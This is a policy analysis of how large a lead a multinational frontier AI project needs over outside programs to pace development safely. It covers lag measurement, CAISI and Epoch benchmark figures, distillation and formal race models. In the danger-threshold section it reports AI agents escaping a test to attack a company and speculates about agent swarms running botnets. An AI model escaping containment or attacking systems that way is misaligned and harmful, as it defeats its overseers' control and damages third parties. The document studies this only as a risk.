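# How far behind an outside AI program must be before it stops creating race pressure

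## What it means for an outside program to be behind

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems built by a given date. Competing American and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. Several researchers have proposed that a group of states instead pool money, chips and staff to train such models together under common rules. Some state or company outside the group would still develop its own models, and the members would have to decide how much that should worry them.

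Suppose the project's staff want six more months to test the safety of their current model before they train a stronger one, while one state outside the project keeps training. The wait could put that state in front if it is three months behind, but almost certainly won't if it is five years behind, though the state may still build something dangerous later. Between these cases there may be a distance just large enough for the project to wait without being overtaken. Looking for it requires defining a few terms that people in this debate often use loosely.

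### Members and outsiders

A *joint project* is a frontier AI program that several states run together under common rules. An *outside program* is an AI program that a non-member state or company runs. Two published proposals show what a joint project might look like.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and AI companies, modeled on the F-35 fighter program. Allies would share costs and supply chips, energy and researchers, while the United States would probably keep control of the main decisions. The memo *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a partnership without the United States or China. Its members would be "bridge powers", meaning countries that have substantial AI talent, data and computing infrastructure but are too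 small to sustain frontier development alone.

The two projects would start from different positions. Belfield expects the allied partnership to have a clear lead over any alternative, because its members make nearly all of the most advanced chips. The bridge powers would start behind both American and Chinese developers, so for some years their most important outsiders would be ahead of them. How far behind an outsider must be therefore matters to Belfield's project from the start. For the bridge powers, it matters only with weaker outsiders, unless their own partnership reaches the frontier.

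Common ownership also doesn't guarantee that anyone asks for the six months. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who contributed to the bridge-power memo, concede in *Access is Not Safety* (2026) that a partnership is not "safety-leaning by default". They claim only that it gives its members the option of a strategy outside the commercial competition. Both projects are also still only proposals. In autumn 2026, twenty countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, issued a joint statement supporting controls on frontier models, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the statement as just a call to action.

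A great power is the obvious candidate to run an outside program, and Belfield names a Chinese state-run project as the rival to beat. A sanctioned state is another candidate. Belfield's paper also includes a plan for a chip agreement that would bar countries without internationally certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. A country that refused the terms would be limited to hardware it could make, smuggle or rent.

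Mid-sized states might choose not to join. Fortune (2026) lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Israel and the United Arab Emirates among the countries that want their own "sovereign AI", and any of these could stay out. Companies could also stay out, at least for a while, because Belfield does not bring in the remaining projects until a late phase of the plan.

### Three ways to say how far behind

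*Lag* is the time between the frontier reaching some level of capability and the outside program reaching the same level. From the leader's side, the same interval is the *lead*. The *capability gap* is the difference between the two programs' scores on some capability scale on a single date. The *compute ratio* compares the computing power available to each side, usually measured by the number of AI chips. It measures an input to AI development, not a result.

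These measures can move in opposite directions, though people use them interchangeably. Suppose a joint project has been gaining 20 points a year on some test and now scores 140. The outsider scores 130, a level the project passed six months ago. The project then stops improving its models for six months but keeps buying chips. The outsider gains 10 points a year.

| | Start of the pause | Six months later |
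|---|---|---|
| Joint project | 140 points | 140 points |
| Outside program | 130 points | 135 points |
| Capability gap | 10 points | 5 points |
| Lag | 6 months | 9 months |
| Compute ratio | 8 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

The gap has halved. The lag has grown by half, because the project passed 135 points three months before the pause began and the pause has now lasted six months. The compute ratio has moved further in the project's favour. The outsider is catching up and will draw level in another six months at its present speed, but a minister who saw only the bottom two rows would conclude that it was falling back. The answer to the minister's question is the remaining gap divided by the outsider's own rate of progress, which none of the three measures gives on its own.

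Real figures show a similar divergence. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one in compute but only a few months in research and development. The compute ratio itself varies widely depending on who counts and what they include. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, uses an estimate of roughly sixteen to one for the top American laboratories against the Chinese ones, which already includes the computing power the Chinese laboratories rent abroad. Parrack's figure for one leading American laboratory against one Chinese counterpart is about 3.5 to one. The October 2025 chip counts that Abecassis and colleagues took from the research group Epoch AI give a ratio of a little under five to one between the two countries.

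These figures don't all contradict one another, because they cover different dates and different sets of chips: a whole country's, those available to its best laboratories, or a single company's. Still, a joint project can learn very little from a ratio without knowing how it was defined.

More compute doesn't give a laboratory a proportional lead, because research can't be divided perfectly into parallel tasks. Parrack estimates that having 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might make a laboratory's research only about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability.

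The word "lead" is also ambiguous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, rightly asks which capabilities the leader is supposed to be ahead on, by how much and for how long. An outsider can be close in one field and far behind in another. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese developers come nearest to American ones in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software over many steps with little supervision. This skill is unusually important for both cyberattacks and further AI research. A single average lag can therefore make an outsider seem safely far behind when it is close in the skill that matters most to the members.

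### Race pressure and pacing

*Race pressure* is the incentive to develop faster, or with less safety work, because a rival might arrive first. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) described the American version, at a time when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international effort to slow development if necessary. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would do better if both held back, but each has a reason to press on whatever the other does. Both press on because doing so wins the market if the rival slows and avoids losing it if the rival doesn't.

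A joint project removes race pressure among its members, since they share one set of models and gain nothing over each other by hurrying. It doesn't remove the pressure from a program outside the project, so that program has to be far enough behind that the project doesn't need to hurry. Belfield argues that a clear lead "would reduce pressures to race", and that the project could then spend the proper time on security and testing.

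Belfield states this as an expected benefit and does not say how many months count as clear. Race pressure also depends on what the members believe, because leaders act on their estimate of how far behind the outsider is. An outsider that is years behind can create a lot of pressure if officials think it is only a few months behind.

*Pacing* means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work and institutions can keep up. Parrack's working definition is running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute laboratories spend on it, while they continue to deploy their existing models. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, states in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. ChinaTalk treats holding back a finished model for longer testing as a separate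 policy from pacing, because capabilities inside the laboratory can keep growing at full speed before the release.

The six months in the opening example count as pacing because the next training run waits, but they are a fairly short delay. Amodei hopes that slowing down might buy an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that he also accepts that the lead limits how far democratic countries can pace. The world also "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to the petition as quoted in Fortune (2026). A joint project would give its members some of those tools for their own models, but the problem of pacing the whole frontier would remain unsolved as long as a serious program ran outside the project.

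### Being overtaken, and being in danger anyway

Members of a joint project could fear two different things from an outsider, and much of the confusion about lags comes from treating them as the same.

The *relative worry* is that the outsider overtakes the members. Suppose that during the six months the outside state becomes the first to automate AI research, so that AI systems do the work of its AI researchers and its progress speeds up. The members would have given away their lead and perhaps the means to regain it. Anthropic states this worry plainly in a policy paper with two scenarios for the US-China contest in 2028. It says the present task of the United States and its allies is largely to avoid squandering their advantage and to decide "not to make it easier for the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] to catch up."

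Being overtaken may be less dangerous than this suggests. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the claim of grave danger from a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". A marginally better model does not by itself bring military dominance, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Anyone who thinks AI will make all of these irrelevant has to explain why the leading state would still control the AI. The less a member state believes that arriving first brings a decisive advantage, the smaller the lead it needs before it can relax.

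The *absolute worry* is that the outsider, while still behind, crosses a *danger threshold*, a capability level at which a system can cause grave harm whether or not others have stronger systems. Amodei's essay gives an example, though it concerns frontier developers. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

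If Amodei's guess is right, an outsider with a constant lag of one year will reach that capability 18 to 24 months after he wrote. By then the joint project will have something stronger, which may help with defence, but the outsider's agents can still escape from a careless test. This can happen without anyone winning a race or anyone in the outside state intending it.

A lag therefore matters differently for the two worries. For the relative worry, it is a margin that the project can keep or use for safety work. For the absolute worry, it is a delay before the outsider reaches a danger threshold, useful to the extent that the members use the time to prepare. An outsider that always stays three years behind never overtakes the project, but it still reaches each threshold three years after the project does. If a joint project speeds up in response to the absolute worry, it widens the gap without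 delaying the outsider, and it may even help the outsider reach the threshold sooner if the outsider learns from the project's models.

### What the Chinese case can stand in for

Most of the evidence on this concerns American and Chinese developers. It fits Belfield's project well because the project would consist largely of the American side and its allies, with China as the named rival. The evidence is much less applicable to a mid-sized or sanctioned outsider.

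The plainest difference is in compute. Abecassis and colleagues put US compute in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip), China's at 231,000, and that of the other six G7 countries combined at 79,000, about a third of China's. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay about their memo on the OECD's AI site, compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Training costs the same however few users a country has, so it is a heavier burden for a small country.

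Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of hardware and energy for one leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though they warn that the method behind these figures is weak. Even so, few would dispute the summary in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) that no middle power can individually match American or Chinese capabilities.

An outside program would also have fewer researchers to draw on. According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that count combines all those countries and includes people who left for American laboratories. A single outside state would have at most a handful of them at home.

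A smaller state has few chips and researchers, so it has to rely on other people's models. It can start from an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters are published for anyone to run and modify. It can also use *distillation*, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both are examples of *fast following*, which means making progress with fewer resources by using the leader's published methods, model outputs, data suppliers and leaks. Chinese developers also do this, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would be about twice as far behind without it. A mid-sized state's program might consist almost entirely of fast following.

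A small outsider's lag depends on decisions by other governments. In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) call the gap between the best systems and the open or cheap alternatives the "frontier premium", and treat it as one of two variables that should drive a middle power's strategy. Abecassis and colleagues expect this gap to grow because they think national security agencies will press developers not to publish models above a certain level of danger.

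Access to closed models can be lost even faster. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey recount that Anthropic opened its Mythos 5 model to European bodies on 2 June 2026, that the US government ordered it ten days later to cut off all foreign nationals, and that the order stood until 1 July. A state that had built its AI effort on that access would have fallen back sharply in an afternoon, with no change in its own chips or staff.

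The Chinese record probably marks the short end of the range of lags for outsiders that train their own models from scratch, because few others could follow as closely. It is less useful for judging a state that downloads a published model and adapts it, because such a state can be about as close as the best open model allows, whatever its own resources. The Chinese case is a partial guide to sanctioned states, since China also works under American chip export controls and makes up some of the shortfall through smuggling and foreign cloud providers. But China had around 15 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2025, and a typical sanctioned state would start with far less.

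## How far behind outside programs are and how the lag is measured

Most estimates from 2026 put Chinese AI developers four to eight months behind American ones. All of these estimates start from test scores, which are percentages that analysts must convert into months. Analysts can reasonably do this in different ways, and their choice of method can change the result by several months, a large difference when the total lag is about seven.

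### Turning scores into months

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks, such as mathematics problems or software bugs to fix. No single benchmark is useful for comparing models for long. Weak models fail nearly every task on a hard benchmark, and strong models solve nearly every task on an easy one, so in both cases the scores are too similar to distinguish the models. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one scale using item response theory, a method from educational testing. They treat each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and estimate the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together.

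The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used the simplest version of this method when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the version that CAISI (2026) describes, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability *p*, where

*p* / (1 − *p*) = e^(θ − δ)

The left side is the odds of success. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to all the recorded successes and failures, then rescaled the abilities so that every 200 points triples the odds. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 times in 100 on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

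Those 460 points are a capability gap. To convert the gap into a lag, the analyst finds the date when the best American model first scored as high as the follower does now. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

Releases come weeks or months apart, so the frontier rises in steps, and a follower's score usually falls between the scores of two of the leader's models. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists three ways to measure the lag: from the release of the leader's model that scored just below the follower, from the release of the one just above, or as the distance between trend lines drawn through each side's best models. CAISI drew trend lines, while Epoch AI calculates the lag for every day and averages the results.

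The lag measured on a single day can mislead. In late September 2025 the best Chinese score on Epoch's index was 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had raised the American frontier to 146.8 on 16 April. Epoch counts scores as equal only if they are within one point, so no Chinese model had yet matched o3, and the lag was a little over five months. None caught up with o3 that autumn, so by mid-December the lag had grown to eight months, though one good Chinese release would have cut it again.

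These methods all look backward, measuring how long ago the frontier reached the follower's current level. The time the follower still needs to reach today's frontier matters more for a pause, and it can be much longer. scaling01 estimates that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, was about five months behind on Epoch's scale. But if the Chinese trend continues, Chinese developers will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. That forecast has a range of about nine to fourteen months and, unlike a backward-looking figure, depends on assumptions about future chips and talent.

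### CAISI's evaluation and the objections to it

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Developers could not have trained for two of the nine, because the tasks are not public. One is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. CAISI built the other, PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a working program in a different programming language.

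DeepSeek's own figures, from different tests that it had chosen, showed the model about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The measured lag was therefore two months on DeepSeek's benchmarks and eight months on the government's.

Critics have questioned whether the government's list is any fairer. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggests a harsher reading, in which the US government announces that US models win on tests only it can run. The commenter adds that small errors in running such tests can skew the results, and that a Chinese evaluator might well have reached the opposite conclusion.

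The complaint about private tests is fair for PortBench, which outsiders can't repeat, but weaker for the evaluation as a whole. CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced the score DeepSeek reported on one science test to check that it was running the model properly. Even without PortBench, DeepSeek's model still trails GPT-5.5 by 33 percentage points on the ARC puzzles and by 39 on the cybersecurity test, though CAISI estimated the cybersecurity score from only part of the test.

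The Decoder also reads CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, and contrasts it with an index from the private evaluation company Artificial Analysis, where the gap has stayed fairly steady. The two charts use different scales and different tests, so they don't settle whether the gap is widening. A gap in points can also widen while the lag in months stays the same, if the frontier is speeding up. In its text, CAISI claims only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months.

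### Epoch's averages and the newest figures

The Epoch Capabilities Index also uses item response theory, but accounts for some benchmarks separating models more sharply than others. On this index, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to late 2025. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest was 14, from the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024.

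Epoch AI also found that open-weight models from all countries were four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026, up from an earlier Epoch figure of three. This differs from the figure for Chinese models, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. At least part of the difference is due to definitions. The open-weight figure covers a later and shorter period and includes American open models. It also counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If Epoch requires the open model to score higher outright, the lag rises from four months to six.

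The stricter figure looks more accurate. The average capability gap over those months was eight points, and scaling01 estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic have recently gained 14 to 18 points a year, excluding Mythos Preview. At that rate, an eight-point gap equals five to seven months of progress. NDTV reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models to be four to seven months behind.

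Kimi K3's measured lag depends heavily on the index used. scaling01 places it about five months behind on Epoch's index but only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives 58 percent of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. According to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026), Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released new models in between.

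The estimates from the end of 2026 are close to the long-run average. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited an Epoch finding that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from about the same time, gives six and a half months. Tom's Hardware also forecasts that the lag could reach nine months, because the US government has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and American developers have made their models harder to copy. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best American model then led the best Chinese one by 65 points to 47, but Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method, so that gap is not directly comparable with July's.

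### Why the Chinese lag is probably longer than it looks

Epoch dates a model from its public release, but American companies often use their strongest models internally for months first. Anthropic's employees had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, as scaling01 notes, six weeks before its launch. Chinese developers seem to release their models sooner. ChinaTalk therefore adds two months to the American lead, though that number is the author's personal estimate. The think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) warns that the gap between internal and public models could grow if a leading company automates its own research.

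A joint project would know the dates of its own internal models, so it wouldn't underestimate its lead in this way. It would be less certain about the outsider's models. A state program run by a military or security service might publish nothing, and the project would then overestimate its lead, which is the opposite of the bias in the Chinese record.

Developers can also train for benchmarks. Epoch says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, perhaps because open-weight developers work harder to raise public scores. The blog gleech suggests that Chinese models may also generalise less well to unseen tasks. Laboratories overstating their own scores seems to matter less. A tracker by SPAR (2026) found that laboratories report scores about five percentage points higher than independent testers do, but found no significant difference between American and Chinese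 laboratories. Inflation that affects both sides equally should largely cancel out in a comparison, but a benchmark list that favours one side would still skew it.

The average also hides large differences between fields. CAISI's results for two models show how large.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity challenges | 71% | 32% |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
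| Repairing software (public) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (private) | 79% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (three tests) | 96–100% | 96–97% |

The two models look almost equal in mathematics, partly because both are near the top of the scale. Chinese models have fallen well short on harder problems. Although scaling01 puts Kimi K3 at the frontier in writing fast code for AI chips, it scored below a seven-month-old OpenAI model on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems.

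Public and private tests give conflicting evidence about the gap in software. The public software test in the table supports ChinaTalk's view that Chinese developers are closest in agentic coding, while PortBench, a private test, shows a gap of 34 points. If PortBench is the better guide, Chinese models look close in coding partly because they were trained for public tests. But PortBench covers only one kind of programming, and CAISI ran it before the stronger Chinese models of the summer came out.

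A lag in months also leaves out how many copies of its model each side can run. A program that matches last year's frontier but has enough chips to run only a few thousand copies is weaker than its one-year lag suggests.

Hidden models and training for benchmarks both make the Chinese lag look shorter than it is, so the headline figures of four to seven months are probably too low. Adding ChinaTalk's two months to Epoch's average or to CAISI's estimate gives nine or ten months, which still leaves very little room for a year-long pause.

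### What a shortage of compute predicts

Researchers have measured lags mainly for China. For other outside programs, it would help to predict the lag from something easier to count, and compute is the obvious candidate.

ChinaTalk describes an estimate by IFP of how far China lags. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, IFP thinks the leading American laboratories' 16-fold compute advantage should alone produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation by Chinese developers shortens this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving a gap of about 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch observes.

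The agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove much, because the result depends heavily on the compute ratio. That ratio is only about five to one between the two countries as a whole, and a Federal Reserve analysis that Just Security cites gives a similar figure. Calculating how the result would change at that ratio requires a more general rule.

Suppose each doubling of compute adds the same number of points to a model's score, and the frontier gains the same number of points every month. A follower with half the leader's compute is then a fixed number of months behind, and one with a quarter is twice as far behind. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so IFP's 13 months come to 3.25 months per doubling. In general,

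lag in months = 13 × log(ratio) / log(16)

This formula is an extrapolation from IFP's one pair of numbers, and neither IFP nor ChinaTalk reports it. For the five-to-one ratio in national chip counts, it gives a lag of between seven and eight months. Compute alone would then explain the whole Chinese lag, and distillation would have hardly shortened it. The 16-fold ratio is better for judging companies, which can train only on the chips they can get. The national ratio would be more accurate for an outside state that took control of all the chips in the country and gave them to one project.

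### What copying gives back

Distillation works because a stronger model's answers are better training material than ordinary text. A developer can also target particular skills by choosing what to ask the stronger model (CNAS, 2026). Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions. The dispute is about firms that distil a rival's models without permission.

A follower can train on solutions that a leader has already found, which saves it the compute needed to discover them. American developers now spend more than half their computing resources on techniques related to reinforcement learning, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many approaches to a problem and learns from those that succeed, which takes a lot of compute. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples from its own strongest model to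 train a small one, whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Anthropic says five Chinese firms collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

Nobody has measured precisely how much distillation helps a whole program. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reviews the patchy evidence and concludes that distillation can probably make compute go several times further, but not ten times. IFP's figure of 6.5 months fits this fairly well. At 3.25 months per doubling, that is two doublings, so distillation would have to make Chinese compute go four times as far. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, quoted in the Hindustan Times article, also thinks the Chinese lag could almost double without distillation.

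Others think people give distillation too much credit. Chan argues in written testimony to a congressional committee that it can improve models only to a limited extent and doesn't fully explain China's progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns that Anthropic reported very mixed, and points out that nobody knows how much other use of the models went undetected. Epoch adds that a model still needs large-scale trial and error of its own to reason well across many kinds of task, so a follower can't reach the frontier just by copying.

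Distillation also works poorly on small models. DeepSeek's R1 scores 71.5 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled copy with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scores 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scores only 33.8 percent. A country that can afford to run only small models would therefore gain less than China has.

Followers also learn from researchers who change jobs or talk to one another, and outsiders can sometimes rebuild a system from public information. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, within seven months of its release. ChinaTalk also mentions that frontier laboratories buy training data and practice environments at a high price, and that sellers offer them more cheaply some months later. Epoch doubts that shared ideas close much of a tenfold compute gap, since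 the leaders can copy the followers too. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime.

American developers' new defences against distillation offer a rough test of how much it contributes to China's progress. Anthropic reports that new defences have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If distillation is worth half a year and the defences hold, the Chinese lag should grow well beyond seven months in 2027. If the lag barely changes, compute efficiency or other kinds of copying must explain more of China's progress than IFP believes. The result will be hard to interpret because tighter rules on renting chips arrived at about the same time, and resellers still offer access to Claude. Copiers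 can also still see the code and actions of a model that works on a user's own computer, even when the developer hides its reasoning.

### Smaller outsiders

A sanctioned state with a thousandth of the leader's compute would have about 1,100 H100 chips, based on the American stock of October 2025. Under the formula, it would be 13 × log(1,000) / log(16), or about 32 months, behind. Its shortage would be more than 60 times as severe as China's, but its lag would be only two and a half times as long, because each doubling of the shortage adds the same 3.25 months.

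The 32-month figure doesn't account for fast following. If distillation makes the state's compute go four times as far, as IFP's figure implies for China, the lag falls to about 26 months. If distillation instead halves the lag whatever the size of the compute shortage, the lag falls to 16 months. The Chinese case can't show which rule is right, because both give the same answer at a compute ratio of 16. The fourfold rule seems safer, though even it may overstate the benefit of distillation, because small models learn poorly from larger ones. The formula may also understate small programs' lag because, as Epoch notes, some technical advances help more at larger scale.

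A state that downloads the best open-weight model would be only four to six months behind, by Epoch's figures. The lag of 26 or 32 months applies to a state that trains its own models, either by choice or because developers have stopped publishing open ones.

There are very few data to check such predictions against. The best test case on Epoch's index is Mistral AI, a French company that Epoch counts among the relatively compute-poor. Its Mistral Medium 3 scored 134.9 in May 2025, within a point of the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That suggests a lag of six or seven months, about the same as China's. But Epoch's margin of error for this model extends down to 124.9, roughly the level of the original GPT-4, and at that score the lag would be about 26 months. Mistral is also a poor model for a state under sanctions, because it is one company in an allied country with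 free access to chips and American-trained staff.

The United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon-40B in May 2023, two months after GPT-4. Epoch scores Falcon-40B at 103.5 and GPT-4 at 126, and estimates that GPT-4 took nearly 90 times as much compute to train. The formula converts that ratio into a lag of about 21 months, which would mean the best model scored 103.5 in the summer of 2021. Epoch's scores can't confirm this because they start in January 2023.

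| Outsider | Scale and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best Chinese models | Epoch AI, average from 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months (4 to 14) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | CAISI, spring 2026 | about 8 months |
| Kimi K3 (China) | Epoch's scale, by scaling01, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| GLM 5.3 (China) | Epoch, from Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Best open-weight models, any country | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
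| Mistral Medium 3 (France) | calculated from Epoch's scores, May 2025 | 6 to 7 months, very uncertain |
| Falcon-40B (UAE) | Epoch's scores, May 2023 | no figure in months; 22 points behind GPT-4 |
| Russia, India, South Korea | not covered by the CAISI and Epoch lag estimates | no figure |

CAISI compares American models only with Chinese ones, and Epoch's lag estimates cover China and open-weight models as a group. Analysts could measure a Russian, Indian or South Korean model on the same scales if its developer let them test it. If the developer refused, the joint project would have to estimate the lag from the program's chips and separately guess how much the program had copied.

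## How large a lead removes the leader's reason to cut safety

Whether a lead is long enough for the leader to be careful depends on how long its safety work takes and how much each side would mind coming second. A seven-month lead is plenty if the safety work takes one month, and far too short if it takes two years. Two of the most relevant formal models of whether to race or be careful disagree. In one, the rival has no effect on the leader's precautions once the lead passes a certain size. In the other, the leader may prefer to race however far behind its rival is.

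### A race with a finish line

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

score = *c* − *s*

and the team with the highest score finishes first. Complete safety therefore costs a team exactly one unit of capability. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

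A team whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and has chosen safety *s*. The follower can still win, but only by pushing its own safety just below *s* − Δ, because it has to make up the whole gap by skimping. Its AI would then work with a probability of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win instead, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking doesn't pay when

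(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing first place, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it started higher, the follower would take the lead by cutting safety, the leader would cut its own to regain first place, and the cuts would continue until the leader reached Δ/*e*. This matches the rule in the original paper, which covers any number of teams and takes Δ as the gap between the best two.

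| Gap | Leader's safety if *e* = 1 | Leader's safety if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The chance of disaster is one minus the leader's safety. With a gap of 0.25, the chance of disaster is 75 percent at *e* = 1 and 50 percent at *e* = 0.5. Once the gap reaches *e*, the leader takes every precaution because the rival no longer gives it a reason to cut safety.

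The model has no dates, but complete safety uses up one unit of capability, so a lead can be roughly converted into time. If complete safety would delay the joint project by six months, the project needs a six-month lead at *e* = 1 and a three-month lead at *e* = 0.5. If the delay would be a year and the outsider is seven months behind, the project can be fully careful only if *e* is below about 0.58. This conversion depends on knowing how much delay complete safety would cause, which nobody knows for frontier AI.

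### Whose enmity counts

Armstrong and his co-authors give every team the same enmity, but the *e* in the derivation is the follower's, because the follower decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. The gap that a joint project needs therefore depends on how much the outside state fears the project's success, and hardly at all on how much the members fear the outsider's. A sanctioned government that expects the project to end its rule might have an enmity close to 1. A friendly mid-sized state that stayed out of the project out of national pride would have a much lower one, so a lag that is too short against the sanctioned state could be more than enough against the friendly one.

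The rule also assumes that the follower understands the danger. A follower that takes no precautions, perhaps because it doesn't believe in the risk, has a score equal to its full capability. The leader stays ahead only if it keeps its safety below Δ, so it needs a gap of 1 before it can be fully careful, regardless of the level of enmity.

Members of a joint project can reduce the gap they need by merging with their closest rivals, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. The best team leads by 0.1 and chooses a safety level of only 0.2. If the top two merge and are at least as capable as the better one was, the nearest rival is at least 0.8 behind and the merged team can be completely safe. This is probably the best argument in the model for a joint project, since nobody has to make extra progress.

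The other way to shrink the required gap is to share the prize, so that the loser has less to fear. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add to the model a pledge by each team to give part of its profits to good causes if it wins. Suppose *e* = 1 and the teams pledge half the prize to causes whose funding they consider 20 percent as bad as a disaster. By the paper's formula, the gap that allows complete safety then falls from 1 to about 0.56. If only the leader makes the pledge, the same reasoning gives 0.6, so a joint project could get most of the benefit without the outsider signing. The outsider would still have to believe the pledge, and Bova, Müller and Harack accept that a winner might become powerful enough to break it.

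### What the teams know about each other

The best-known result in the paper is that teams can be safer when they know less. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and average the chance of disaster over all the draws. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with risk-taking. They compare teams that know nobody's capability (not even their own), teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

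| | Nobody's | Only their own | Everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

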